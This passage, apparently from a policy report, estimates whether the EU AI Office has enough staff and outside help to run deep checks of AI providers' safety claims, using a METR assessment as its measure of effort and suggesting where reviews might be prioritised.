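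The Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late September, the *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newspaper also found that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs, and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

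METR's November assessment gives a rough idea of how much work a thorough check takes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and going through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. That is about 27 weeks of work for one person, on one question at one company.

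Suppose the Office ran a check of that depth once a year on each of the Code's four mandatory risks at each provider. With the 5 to 15 providers the Code's drafters expected, the checks would occupy 12 to 38 people, assuming each works 44 weeks a year. The higher figure is roughly the whole unit, which also has to read incoming reports, follow up incidents and prepare any proceedings.

Outside help makes this easier. The Office can draw on its lead scientific adviser and the Scientific Panel, and can hire experts for a particular evaluation. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety. Contractors can build and run tests, but officials still have to decide which claims to test and what to do about the results.

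The Office will probably have to be selective even with this help. It could check every provider's compute figures with fairly little effort and save deep reviews for cases where a company's argument depends on one doubtful claim. After METR's October review, the reliability of Anthropic's internal monitoring would be an obvious candidate for a deep review.
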